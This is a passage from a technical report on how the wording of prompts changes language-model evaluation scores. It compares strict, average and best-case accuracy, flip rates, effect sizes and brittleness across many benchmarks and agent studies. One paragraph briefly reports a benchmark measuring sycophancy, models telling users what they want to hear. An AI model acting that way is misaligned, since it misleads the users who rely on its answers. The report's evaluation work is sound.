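"Worst case" can also mean the single wording with the lowest score over the whole set, which in that table is rewording 2, at 50%. Strict accuracy can't be higher than this figure and is usually lower, because different inputs fail under different wordings. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that one template is rarely the worst on every example, and therefore prefers to measure variation on each example. The worst single wording matters to a company choosing one template for all its users. If users write their own requests, the worst wording of each input is more relevant. (Worst-tail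 Degradation is different again, since it selects the worst inputs rather than the worst wordings.)

### The worst prompt

Cao and colleagues proposed their worst-case score in 2024 as a lower bound on a model's performance. GPT-4 wrote the ten paraphrases of each query, and people checked and revised them. The scores are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, so 50% means a model's answers are as good as GPT-4 Turbo's.

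Llama-2-70b-chat scored 32.2% on the original queries and averaged 29.2% over all eleven wordings. Its score was 54.9% with the best wording of each query and 9.4% with the worst. Comparing worst-case scores can change which model looks better. Llama-2-13b-chat beat Llama-2-7b-chat on the original wording (27.5% against 25.6%) but scored slightly lower on the worst (4.8% against 5.4%).

Cao and colleagues found no way to predict which wording would do worst, though such a method could save evaluators a lot of work. All the Llama models shared the same worst wording in only 2% of cases. When they showed a model two wordings and asked which would help it answer better, it chose correctly 50–53% of the time, which is close to chance. Neither the model's internal states nor how predictable the text was to the model helped much in predicting the worst wording.

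One method combines the model's word probabilities across all eleven wordings to write a single answer. It raised the worst-case score of Llama-2-70b-chat from 9.4% to 31.4%, but took several times as much computing. It also lowered the average score of Llama-2-13b-chat from 24.0% to 17.3%.

### Thirteen models on four tasks

Win rates are graded scores, so they do not measure how often a right answer becomes a wrong one. Faghih and colleagues used questions with definite answers: 1,129 from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA (which targets common misconceptions), 989 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 152 from MATH-500 (harder mathematics).

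GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. Each prompt asked for either a structural change, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as formal or casual. A paraphrase then had to pass three filters:

1. It shared less than 80% of its words with the original, measured against the shorter of the two.
2. GPT-4.1-mini judged that it asked for exactly the same thing.
3. A separate language model found that the original implied the paraphrase and the paraphrase implied the original.

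On GSM8K, an average of 8.4 paraphrases per question passed the filters. Five people checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filters on 92–98% of them, depending on the dataset.

The 13 models were four from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1), two Llama models and seven Qwen models. They ran without random sampling, so differences between answers should come from the wording. A panel of four models labelled each answer in the two factual tasks as correct, incorrect or not attempted, while mathematics answers were marked right or wrong.

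Faghih and colleagues then computed two measures of instability:

- The mismatch rate is the share of questions where the label for the original wording differs from the most common label across the wordings.
- The non-determinism rate is the share of questions that receive at least two different labels. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with randomness in the model.

Average accuracy over the paraphrases stayed within 7.3 points of accuracy on the original wording. Majority-vote accuracy, which scores each question by its most common label, often changed even less. The mismatch rate was often much larger than these changes. For Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, majority-vote accuracy did not change, but the mismatch rate was 23.12%. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, accuracy changed by 0.1 points and the mismatch rate was 13.94%.

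### Wrong answers and refusals to answer

These mismatch rates count any change among three labels, so they are not the same as flip rates. A model that answers wrongly under one wording and says it doesn't know under another counts as unstable, although it was never right. Faghih and colleagues also report separately how often a right answer was lost and how often one was gained. All figures below are percentages of questions, except the change in accuracy, which is in percentage points.

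| Model and task | Change in majority-vote accuracy | Mismatch rate | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Switches between wrong and not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 0.0 | 23.1 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | +0.1 | 13.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, SimpleQA | −0.5 | 21.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 20.7 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, MATH-500 | −4.7 | 23.3 | 14.0 | 9.3 | Not applicable |

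In the most striking case, Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, only about half of the mismatches involve a right answer. On SimpleQA, the same model got just 1.1% of the original questions right, so nearly all of its 21.8% mismatch rate comes from switching between wrong answers and no answer. According to the paper's introduction, up to 23% of questions "receive different correctness labels after paraphrasing". If only changes between right and wrong count, that figure holds only for Qwen-3 0.6B on MATH-500, the smallest model on the smallest task, where 30 of 129 questions changed.

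Cancellation is still clear after this correction. GPT-4.1 flipped on about 8.8% of the SimpleQA questions, yet its accuracy hardly moved.

Switching between a wrong answer and no answer can also matter, because a wrong answer may mislead the user. Qwen-3 1.7B answered 36.5% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly in their original wording, but only 27.0% when its answer was chosen by majority vote over the wordings. An auditor should report these switches separately from flips.

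The mismatch rate also leaves out a lot of disagreement, because it counts only disagreement that changes the majority. GPT-4.1 had a mismatch rate of only 3.1% on GSM8K, but it got 26.5% of the questions right under some wordings and wrong under others.

### How far apart the best and strict scores are

The next table shows strict, average and best-case accuracy for a selection of models, with accuracy on the original wording for comparison.

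| Model and task | Strict | Original wording | Average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 25.0% | 38.3% | 37.4% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 58.5% | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 70.0% | 94.0% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 7.6% | 19.8% | 17.4% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3 8B, TruthfulQA | 13.1% | 28.8% | 29.6% | 51.0% |
| Qwen-3 32B, TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 65.2% | 61.3% | 75.5% |
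| Qwen-3 32B with reasoning, TruthfulQA | 69.8% | 81.8% | 80.3% | 87.6% |

Arithmetic guarantees the order of these scores, with strict lowest and best case highest, since a model can't be right under every wording without being right under the original one. Faghih and colleagues present this order as a consistent finding across models, but only the gaps between the scores are informative. GPT-4.1 got 76.3% of the TruthfulQA questions right as written, but almost a quarter of those correct answers depended on the wording.

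The strict scores for mathematics need care because the appendix contains two different sets. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, one is 70.0% and the other is 87.2%. When answers can only be right or wrong, best-case accuracy minus strict accuracy must equal the non-determinism rate, which is the share of questions with mixed results. That rate is 26.5% in the appendix, which fits the 70.0% score exactly (96.5 − 70.0 = 26.5), but 15.1% in the main results.

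Faghih and colleagues interpret best-case accuracy as a measure of latent knowledge. They argue that a model is very unlikely to guess a specific name or number by chance, so one correct answer is strong evidence that it knows the fact. This argument is convincing for SimpleQA but less so for TruthfulQA, where a question about a popular myth may have only two or three plausible answers, and several attempts make a lucky guess more likely.

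Even when a model has latent knowledge, it is of little use to someone who can't tell which of the model's answers is right. Faghih and colleagues tried to recover some of this knowledge by having models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of seven models gave more correct answers, but several also gave many more wrong ones because they declined to answer less often. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% to 12.3% correct, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1 gained 2.4 points in correct answers with almost no increase in wrong ones.

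Reasoning before answering made a larger difference on some tasks. It raised Qwen-3 32B's strict accuracy on TruthfulQA from 44.1% to 69.8%, although the two figures cover somewhat different sets of questions. On SimpleQA, the same model's mismatch rate rose from 15.0% to 20.5% with reasoning, which is further evidence that reasoning helps little on questions that only test recall.

### The number of wordings

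A strict score means little unless the reader knows k, the number of wordings tested. Each added wording gives the model another chance to fail or succeed, so as k grows, strict accuracy never rises and best-case accuracy never falls.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, set out the formulas for repeated runs of the same question, and they apply equally to wordings drawn at random. Write θᵢ for the probability that the model gets input i right under a random wording. If the results on an input are independent of one another once θᵢ is fixed, then

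Average accuracy = mean of θᵢ

Strict accuracy = mean of θᵢᵏ

Best-case accuracy = mean of 1 − (1 − θᵢ)ᵏ

where each mean is over the inputs. With one wording, all three are the same.

Suppose model A has a 90% chance of success on each wording of every input, independently of the other wordings. Model B succeeds on every wording of 90% of the inputs and fails on every wording of the other 10%. Both have an average accuracy of 90%.

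| Number of wordings, k | Strict accuracy, model A | Strict accuracy, model B | Best-case accuracy, model A | Best-case accuracy, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 90% | over 99.9% | 90% |

Model A looks far less reliable than model B at k = 5 and completely unreliable at k = 20, although only the number of tests has changed. Model A also has the higher best-case score. The two models differ only in how their failures are spread over the inputs.

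Real models fall between these extremes. GPT-4.1 averaged 89.7% on GSM8K with about 8.4 paraphrases per question. Its strict accuracy would be about 40% if it behaved like model A and 89.7% if it behaved like model B. The measured figure was 70.0%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which is about repeated trials of agents, recommends treating a large gap like the one between 40% and 70.0% as a warning that the trials share some cause and are not independent. Here, an obvious possible cause is that some questions are harder than others under any wording.

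Cao and colleagues measured how the worst-case score changes with the number of wordings tested. They had eleven wordings, the original and ten paraphrases, and averaged the worst-case score over every possible subset of each size. For Llama-2-70b-chat, it was 29.2% with one wording, 21.0% with two, 14.0% with five and 9.4% with all eleven. They chose ten paraphrases because the score was levelling off, but it still fell by a third between five wordings and eleven.

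The non-determinism rate has the same problem. For model A, it rises from 18% with two wordings to 41% with five and 65% with ten. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that real models also gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases rose from zero to five. PromptSensiScore averages over pairs of wordings, so its expected value for model A is 18% however many wordings are used. This makes it safer for comparing studies that use different numbers of wordings. The mismatch rate is also fairly stable, settling near 10% for model A as the number of wordings grows.

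Evaluators who want to compare strict scores can bring them to the same k. If a model gets an input right under c of n wordings, its strict score at a smaller k is the share of all subsets of k wordings that contain only successes:

Strict score at k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the matching formula for the best case, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). For an input that succeeds under eight of ten wordings, the strict score at k = 5 is 56/252, or 22%. Simply raising the observed success rate to the fifth power gives 33%, which is too high. This correction would be useful for the data of Faghih and colleagues, where a question with more surviving paraphrases faced a harder test.

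The subset method only works if k is no larger than the number of wordings tested. For larger k, Tironi and colleagues estimate how success rates are distributed over the inputs and calculate the scores from that distribution. Using five runs for each of 3,600 science questions, they predicted strict and best-case-type scores at k = 60 with an average error of 1.4 points, compared with 13.7 for the simple method. They recommend direct counting whenever there are enough runs.

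### Newer models

The models that Faghih and colleagues tested are now several generations old. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models including the more recent GPT-5. Its 541 prompts contain requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. GPT-5 satisfied 95.9% of the original prompts. It succeeded on both the original and one rewording for 93.3% of prompts, and on the original and three rewordings for 90.4%. GPT-3.5-turbo satisfied 61.6% of the original prompts, and succeeded on the original and three rewordings for 48.4%.

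The gap therefore shrinks considerably in better models but doesn't disappear. Dong and colleagues also report a much lower figure for GPT-5, 78.4% at k = 10, but some of those ten prompts add or change requirements, such as asking for "around 450 words" instead of "at least 400 words", which makes them a reasonable test of reliability but not of robustness to rewording.

Strict scores can also reverse a ranking. Gemma-3-IT-27B satisfied 84.3% of the original prompts and 77.8% of the sets of four wordings. Another open model scored higher on the original prompts (87.6%) but lower on the sets (75.6%).

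Some studies of recent models conclude from averages alone that wording hardly matters. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models misuse stored memories about a user, compared failure rates on 50 samples before and after paraphrasing. GPT-5.2 failed a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on 52% of the samples both times. This supports the claim that paraphrasing has little effect on the benchmark's overall rates, but as many as 48 of the 50 individual results could still have switched between pass and fail.

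### When the worst case is the right standard

Strict accuracy is the right standard when one failure does harm that later successes can't undo. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 business assignments, such as processing refunds, changing bookings and granting staff access to software. Each agent attempted every assignment 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the assignments all 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of attempts, only nine points lower, but completed just 17.6% of the assignments all 20 times, 30 points lower. The second gap matters to a company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised. The study repeated the same assignments without rewording them, so its results show how far average and strict scores can differ in current models, but not how much wording contributes.

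Strict accuracy also suits a service that must give people a correct decision however they word their requests, as with the benefit claims mentioned earlier. But the non-determinism rate measures equal treatment more directly, because strict accuracy counts a question that the model always gets wrong as a failure, even though everyone who asks it is treated alike.

For many other uses, the strict standard is too harsh. If the tested wordings resemble the ones people use, someone who asks a question once has a chance of a right answer equal to the average accuracy. *PrefPO* (2026) points out that a prompt that works 95% of the time passes 20 runs in a row only about 36% of the time, yet a 95% success rate is reliable enough for a tool that drafts emails for someone to check. The strict score also treats an input that fails under one wording in twenty the same as one that fails under all twenty,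 even if the one failure comes from an odd phrasing that few people would use or a rewording that accidentally changes the meaning.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) propose different scores for people who develop models and people who build products with them. The choice of k should also depend on how the model is used. If a clerk reviews every fifth decision, the relevant figure is the chance of four correct decisions in a row, not a strict score over 20 wordings.

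## Measuring robustness task by task

An audit usually concerns one use of a model, such as sorting benefit claims, and the auditor needs to know how far the score for that use falls when the wording changes. Task-level measures capture this drop, but they don't detect flips that offset each other within the task.

### Drop, range and spread

Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *CreditAudit*, tested 13 models on GPQA, TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro under ten system prompts. The prompts differed in ways that a product team might introduce in a routine update, such as asking for a concise answer, a careful check, or only the letter of the chosen option. The questions stayed the same. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored as follows on MMLU-Pro:

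| System prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 77 | 74 | 75 | 72 | 51 | 73 | 71 | 45 | 74 | 74 |

An evaluator can summarise this row in several ways:

- The drop is the original score minus the score under a variant. If prompt 0 is the original, prompt 7 causes a drop of 32 points, and the average drop over the other nine prompts is 9.3 points.
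- The relative drop divides by the original score. For prompt 7 it is 32/77, or 42%. This is the Performance Drop Rate from the start of this report.
- The range is the best score minus the worst, which is also 32 points here.
- The spread is the standard deviation of the scores, roughly their typical distance from the mean. Here it is 11.1 points around a mean of 68.6.

A drop depends on which wording counts as the original. If the product had launched with prompt 7, every other prompt would look like an improvement. The range and the standard deviation don't depend on that choice, but the range tends to grow as the evaluator tries more variants. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected range is about 1.1 standard deviations with two variants and 3.1 with ten. The standard deviation is therefore safer for comparing studies that used different numbers of variants. However, it hides the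 pattern in this row, where eight prompts scored between 71% and 77% and two did far worse, so an auditor should also ask for the separate scores.

For a company that can choose one prompt and keep it, Mizrahi and colleagues recommend comparing models by their scores with their best instruction templates, confirmed on fresh questions. They recommend that model developers report the average over templates. The best and average scores can differ widely. On a rhyming task, two older open models, Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b, tied for first place at 74% with their best templates but averaged only 17% and 15%. For products that offer many tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues multiply the best score by one minus the gap between best and average, which lowers both models' scores from 0.74 to about 0.3.

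### When the starting score is zero

Relative drop is popular because it accounts for the model's original score. But it is undefined if the original score is zero and the new score is higher, and it can be very large in magnitude when the original score is small. In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) also object that it treats gains and losses differently. A fall from 80% to 10% is a relative drop of 87.5%, while a rise from 10% to 80% is a relative drop of −700%.

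The problem is worst when evaluators compute relative drop for each question and then average, because a question's original score is often zero, which makes its relative drop undefined. Evaluators usually leave out the undefined cases, which include every question where the variant turned a wrong answer into a right one. In the earlier suite of 100 questions, ten wrong answers became right and ten right answers became wrong. If evaluators leave out the ten gains and count questions answered wrong both times as having no drop, ten of the remaining 90 questions have a relative drop of 100% and the rest have zero. The average is 11%, although the model scored 80% both times.

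Ackerman and colleagues replace relative drop with Cohen's h, a standard effect size for the difference between two proportions. An effect size describes how large a difference is, independently of the number of observations. For a score of p before the change and q after it,

h = 2 · arcsin(√q) − 2 · arcsin(√p)

Cohen's h runs from −π to π, and Ackerman and colleagues divide it by π to get a scale from −1 to 1. It is defined for every pair of scores, and swapping the two scores only changes its sign.

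| Score before → after | Change in points | Relative drop | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% → 10% | −70 | 87.5% | −1.57 |
| 10% → 80% | +70 | −700% | +1.57 |
| 0% → 10% | +10 | Undefined | +0.64 |
| 100% → 98% | −2 | 2% | −0.28 |
| 50% → 48% | −2 | 4% | −0.04 |

The last two rows show how differently the measures treat the same two-point loss. Scores near 50% vary more by chance than scores near 0% or 100%, so a two-point change is easier to detect at the ends of the scale. The arcsine accounts for this by stretching the ends. This is useful for tasks where the model should never fail and two failures in a hundred are a real change. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, but these labels come from general statistics and don't measure how much harm a change does, so an auditor should report the scores alongside them.

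Ackerman and colleagues used the measure at the input level, applying it to each question and its variants, but the formula works equally well on a task's two scores. Their variants included typing errors, changed capitals and paraphrases. They tested seven models on PopQA (facts about people, books and countries), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and a set of statements that may insult a social group. Llama 3 70B and Granite-Chat 13B were least robust on different tasks. On the scale from 0 to 1, Llama's average absolute effect was largest on PopQA (0.15) and was 0.07 on each of the others. Granite's was smallest on PopQA (0.08) and largest on the statements about social groups (0.18).

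### One bad task in a steady suite

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 32 points on MMLU-Pro between prompts 0 and 7, but its average over the three benchmarks hardly reflects this:

| System prompt | GPQA | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | Suite average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 79 | 77 | 67.0 |
| 7 | 62 | 83 | 45 | 63.3 |
| Change | +17 | +4 | −32 | −3.7 |

A 17-point gain on GPQA offset more than half of the loss. The other 12 models lost an average of only about one point on MMLU-Pro with the same switch, so prompt 7 is not simply a bad prompt for that task.

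Song and colleagues turn the spread of the suite average into a credit grade, from AAA for the steadiest quarter of the models to BBB for the least steady quarter. The grades are relative, so a quarter of the models would get BBB even if all 13 were very steady. A model's suite spread can also be much smaller than its spread on a single benchmark. Flash-Lite gets the lowest grade, with a suite spread of 2.6 points, but its spread on one benchmark is 11.1 points. Seed-1.6-Flash has the smallest suite spread, 0.6 points, and a grade of AAA, but its spread on TruthfulQA is 2.7 points, the same as that of GLM-4.5-Air, which has a grade of BBB. Song and colleagues publish the spread for each benchmark and advise buyers to check the one closest to their own use. Small differences there mean little. The scores are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions per benchmark, so a spread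 of two or three points would be two or three questions.

### Which changes matter for which task

The type of change that causes trouble also depends on the task. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, applied up to 17 types of change to six tasks, with about 100 changed inputs for each type. GPT-4o wrote the changes, and people checked them. The score is the flip rate for each task. (For finding names, it uses a graded score instead of right or wrong.) These are GPT-5's results on four of the tasks, as percentages:

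| Change | Finding names in text | Working out whom a pronoun refers to | School mathematics | Following exact instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and objects from other regions | 22.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Capital letters | 9.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 9.1 |
| Active to passive voice | 8.3 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Casual style | 7.4 | 14.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Singaporean English | 7.0 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 11.0 |

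An auditor who tested only school mathematics would conclude that almost nothing affects GPT-5. The difference between tasks is even larger for Llama 3.1, where passive sentences changed 30.5% of the results on pronouns but only 4.5% on names. Some of these differences probably arise because most of the models used capitals to identify names and, when following instructions, sometimes confused the capitals in a prompt with a request about capitals.

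Each cell in the table covers about 100 inputs, so a difference of two points is only about two inputs. The largest figure, 22.0, consists mostly of improvements, because the models usually did better at identifying names from other regions. A signed drop would have made that clear. Otmakhova and colleagues also added negations, which caused many of the largest changes, but a negation often changes the correct answer. The negation results therefore concern whether a model responds to a real difference, rather than whether it is robust to harmless changes.

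In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of changing words and changing sentence structure. They tested 23 models on MMLU (an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro), 1,000 questions from SQuAD (whose answers appear in a Wikipedia passage) and AMEGA (which scores written answers about medical cases out of 50). A language model made the word changes by substituting synonyms. For the structural changes, a grammar parser identified a possible rearrangement, such as active to passive, and the same language model carried it out.

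| Benchmark | Average drop from synonyms | Average drop from rearranged sentences |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.7 points | 1.6 points |
| SQuAD (graded for partial overlap) | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |
| AMEGA | 1.25 out of 50 | 0.54 out of 50 |

The same model could be much less robust on one benchmark than on another. Replacing words with synonyms lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 8.8 points on MMLU but by only 0.1 points on AMEGA, which uses a 50-point scale.

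Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely on surface word patterns, but part of the MMLU drop may have occurred because replacing words with synonyms made some questions harder to answer. In their example, the synonym step changed the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", although the prompt asked for specialist terms to stay the same. Even a person who knew the theory well might hesitate over that answer. On SQuAD, Kostić and colleagues kept the answer unchanged, which may partly explain the smaller drop. Before saying that a model is more sensitive on one task than another, an auditor has to check that the changes were equally harmless on both.

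### Agents

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for agents in *AgentPerturb*, running ten models on 25 assignments from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains work from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon contains long jobs that use several software tools. Each assignment had 12 altered versions. Each version changed either the user's request, the written procedure, the earlier conversation or the description of the tools, by removing information, adding irrelevant information or introducing an error.

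| Model | APEX-Agents, before → after | Relative drop | Toolathlon, before → after | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
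| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

Kimi-K3 had the smallest relative drop of the ten models on APEX-Agents but a middling one on Toolathlon. Across the five models with full results, the most harmful change on APEX-Agents was errors in the written procedure, narrowly ahead of several others. On Toolathlon, it was missing information in the user's request, by a wide margin.

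Which benchmark showed the larger drop depends on the measure. The average score fell by 15.3 points on APEX-Agents and 6.6 on Toolathlon, but the relative drop was larger on Toolathlon because the models started lower there. Xu and colleagues compare only relative drops across the two, since APEX-Agents gives partial credit and Toolathlon does not. But GLM-5.2's starting score of 16% on Toolathlon represents only four successes in 25 assignments. Each agent attempted each version only once, so one lucky or unlucky run in that starting score would change the relative drop considerably.

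These changes are also harsher than a rewording. Some versions omit a fact the agent needs, so the agent should ask the user for it. The results support the claim that an agent's weak points vary with the kind of work, but they don't measure how sensitive these agents are to harmless rewording.

### Does robustness come with competence?

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* argues that robustness depends mainly on how well a model has mastered a task, that models will become robust as their scores rise, and that researchers may need to measure robustness less. This is close to the view that robustness simply follows accuracy. If that view were right, an auditor could infer a model's robustness from its ordinary accuracy score.

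The paper counts an input as robust only if the model gives an equivalent answer under every configuration tested. A task's robustness is the share of its inputs that are robust. A model that always gives the same wrong answer is robust by this definition.

The experiment tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The datasets ranged from IMDB, which involves judging film reviews, to GPQA. The 24 configurations combined two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three noise settings and two levels of random sampling. Average accuracy ranged from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDB, and each extra point of accuracy was associated with about one extra point of robustness. On IMDB, 81% to 94% of reviews got the same answer under all 24 configurations.

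To check that this was more than a side effect of high scores, the paper compares the models with a random baseline. The baseline assumes that a model with accuracy p has a chance p of success on every question in every configuration, so its chance of succeeding all 24 times is p²⁴. That is about 48% at 97% accuracy, 14% at 92% and less than 1% at 80%. The models beat the baseline by an average of 43 points on IMDB and 63 points on BoolQ.

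This baseline is easy to beat. It describes model A from the previous section, and any model whose accuracy varies from question to question will have a higher strict score than model A at the same average accuracy. Beating the baseline is therefore evidence of the undisputed fact that questions differ in difficulty, but a model could do so while still being quite sensitive to wording.

Part of the link between accuracy and robustness is arithmetic. If a model's accuracy averages p over k configurations, the share of questions it ever gets wrong is at most k(1 − p), because each of those questions accounts for at least one error. With 24 configurations and 97% accuracy, that limit is 72%, so the model must answer at least 28% of the questions correctly in every configuration. This guaranteed minimum is 76% at 99% accuracy and zero at 92%. The high scores on IMDB therefore guarantee some robustness,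 but far less than the 81–94% observed.

Low robustness on hard tasks isn't mathematically inevitable either, since a model could give the same wrong answer every time. Evidently, this doesn't happen very often. A likely explanation is that a model's responses vary less when it has learned the answer than when it is guessing, which would make right answers more stable than wrong ones. The paper's main finding, that models are more robust on easier tasks, is therefore probably real.

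Arithmetic affects a robustness measure more when the measure uses scores instead of answers. The paper also draws on ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, where robustness is one minus the average range of a question's scores. A model that always fails has a range of zero, and so a perfect robustness of one. On ToRR's financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B got 4% right but had the highest robustness of 14 models, 0.63, while Gemini 1.5 Pro got 47% right and had a robustness of 0.59.

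The claim that the model itself matters little is less well supported. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were both 94% accurate, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. Llama 4 Scout was less accurate, at 88%, but was consistent on about 75%.

Other studies also find models whose robustness does not follow their accuracy or size. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest starting score and the largest relative drop, while Kimi-K3 had the lowest starting score and the smallest relative drop. Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are one point apart on a general capability index, but their drops were 46.6% and 4.4%, respectively. Xu and colleagues found a weak tendency for more capable models to lose less, but it was not statistically significant in their sample of ten models.

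Otmakhova and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on school mathematics. The average share of changed results fell from 10.8% with 8 billion parameters to 4.2% with 70 billion, then rose slightly to 5.5% with 405 billion. Reasoning did not help on every task. The results of DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, changed less often than the largest Llama's on mathematics (2.0% against 5.5%) but about twice as often on finding names (13.0% against 6.4%).

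Some of the evidence against the competence view is itself arithmetic. Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more on MMLU when synonyms replaced the original words, with a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of size and the drop. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models lost less. But MMLU questions have four options, so guessing alone gets 25%, and the smallest models had almost nothing to lose. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% and fell by 0.9 points. Dividing each drop by the part of the score above 25% gives a different picture:

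| Model | Original MMLU score | Drop from synonyms | Drop as a share of the score above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0% | 7.0 points | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 points | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 points | 24% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 points | 16% |

In both families, the larger model now looks more robust, so the MMLU result is poor evidence that size makes a model fragile. Comparisons between models with equal or nearly equal accuracy are more convincing, because their scores can fall by about the same amount. They suggest that we can expect fewer problems on a task where a model scores high, but that the model still needs to be tested.

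### When a task-level measure is the better one

A task-level drop works best when a change pushes most of the affected inputs in the same direction, as an edit to a shared instruction often does. In one of the templates that Mizrahi and colleagues tested, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in a request for a word without a certain letter raised Flan-T5-XL's accuracy from 19% to 81% and lowered Flan-T5-large's from 54% to 12%. Nobody needs to study individual inputs to see that the edit matters, and a manager can easily turn the signed drop into an expected number of extra errors.

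Measuring robustness for a whole task also takes far fewer runs than measuring it for each question. Suppose an auditor asks 500 questions once under each of two wordings, which takes 1,000 runs, and 20% of the results flip. If gains and losses are about equal, the standard error of the change in score (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(0.20/500), or 2 percentage points. A consistent fall of five or six points would therefore stand out. Judging each question separately requires many repeats. Running every question 20 times under each wording would take 20,000 runs and still leave a lot of noise in the result for each question.

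An auditor with a small budget can start with the signed drop in score for each task and reserve repeated runs for the tasks where individual failures matter most, even if the scores on those tasks barely changed.

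## Splitting the variation between hard questions and unstable wording

A model might score 80% on a task because a fifth of the questions are too hard for it, or because any question can go wrong under an unlucky wording. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, even though a company would handle them differently. It could send known hard questions to a person, but it can't do that when the wording determines which questions fail.

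*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) splits the variation in a model's right and wrong answers into a part that comes from differences between questions and a part that comes from changes to the same question. The brittleness score is the second part's share of the total, and it runs from 0 to 1.

### Deriving the two parts

The calculation starts from the table of results. The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean. For a table of zeros and ones it depends only on p̄, the share of ones:

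Total variance = p̄(1 − p̄)

This variance is highest, at 0.25, when the model gets half of its answers right, and zero when its answers are all right or all wrong.

Now write pᵢ for the share of wordings under which the model gets input i right. The variance between inputs is the variance of these success rates. The variance within an input is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), by the same rule as for the whole table, and the evaluator averages it over the N inputs:

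Between-input variance = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² = (1/N) · Σ pᵢ² − p̄²

Within-input variance = (1/N) · Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = p̄ − (1/N) · Σ pᵢ²

When the two are added, the sums of squares cancel and leave p̄ − p̄², which is the total variance. So the split is exact, and

Brittleness = within-input variance / total variance

In the four-input table at the start of this report, the success rates are 2/3, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The total variance is 0.222 and the within-input variance is 0.167, so brittleness is 0.75.

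Two wordings drawn at random give different results on input i with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the average flip rate is exactly twice the within-input variance. PromptSensiScore is slightly higher than this flip rate because it never compares a wording with itself. The brittleness score goes a step further and divides the within-input variance by the total variance.

For a model tested on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up the within-input variances across the benchmarks and divide by the sum of the total variances. For a benchmark, they do the same calculation across the models tested on it.

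### Two models that both score 80%

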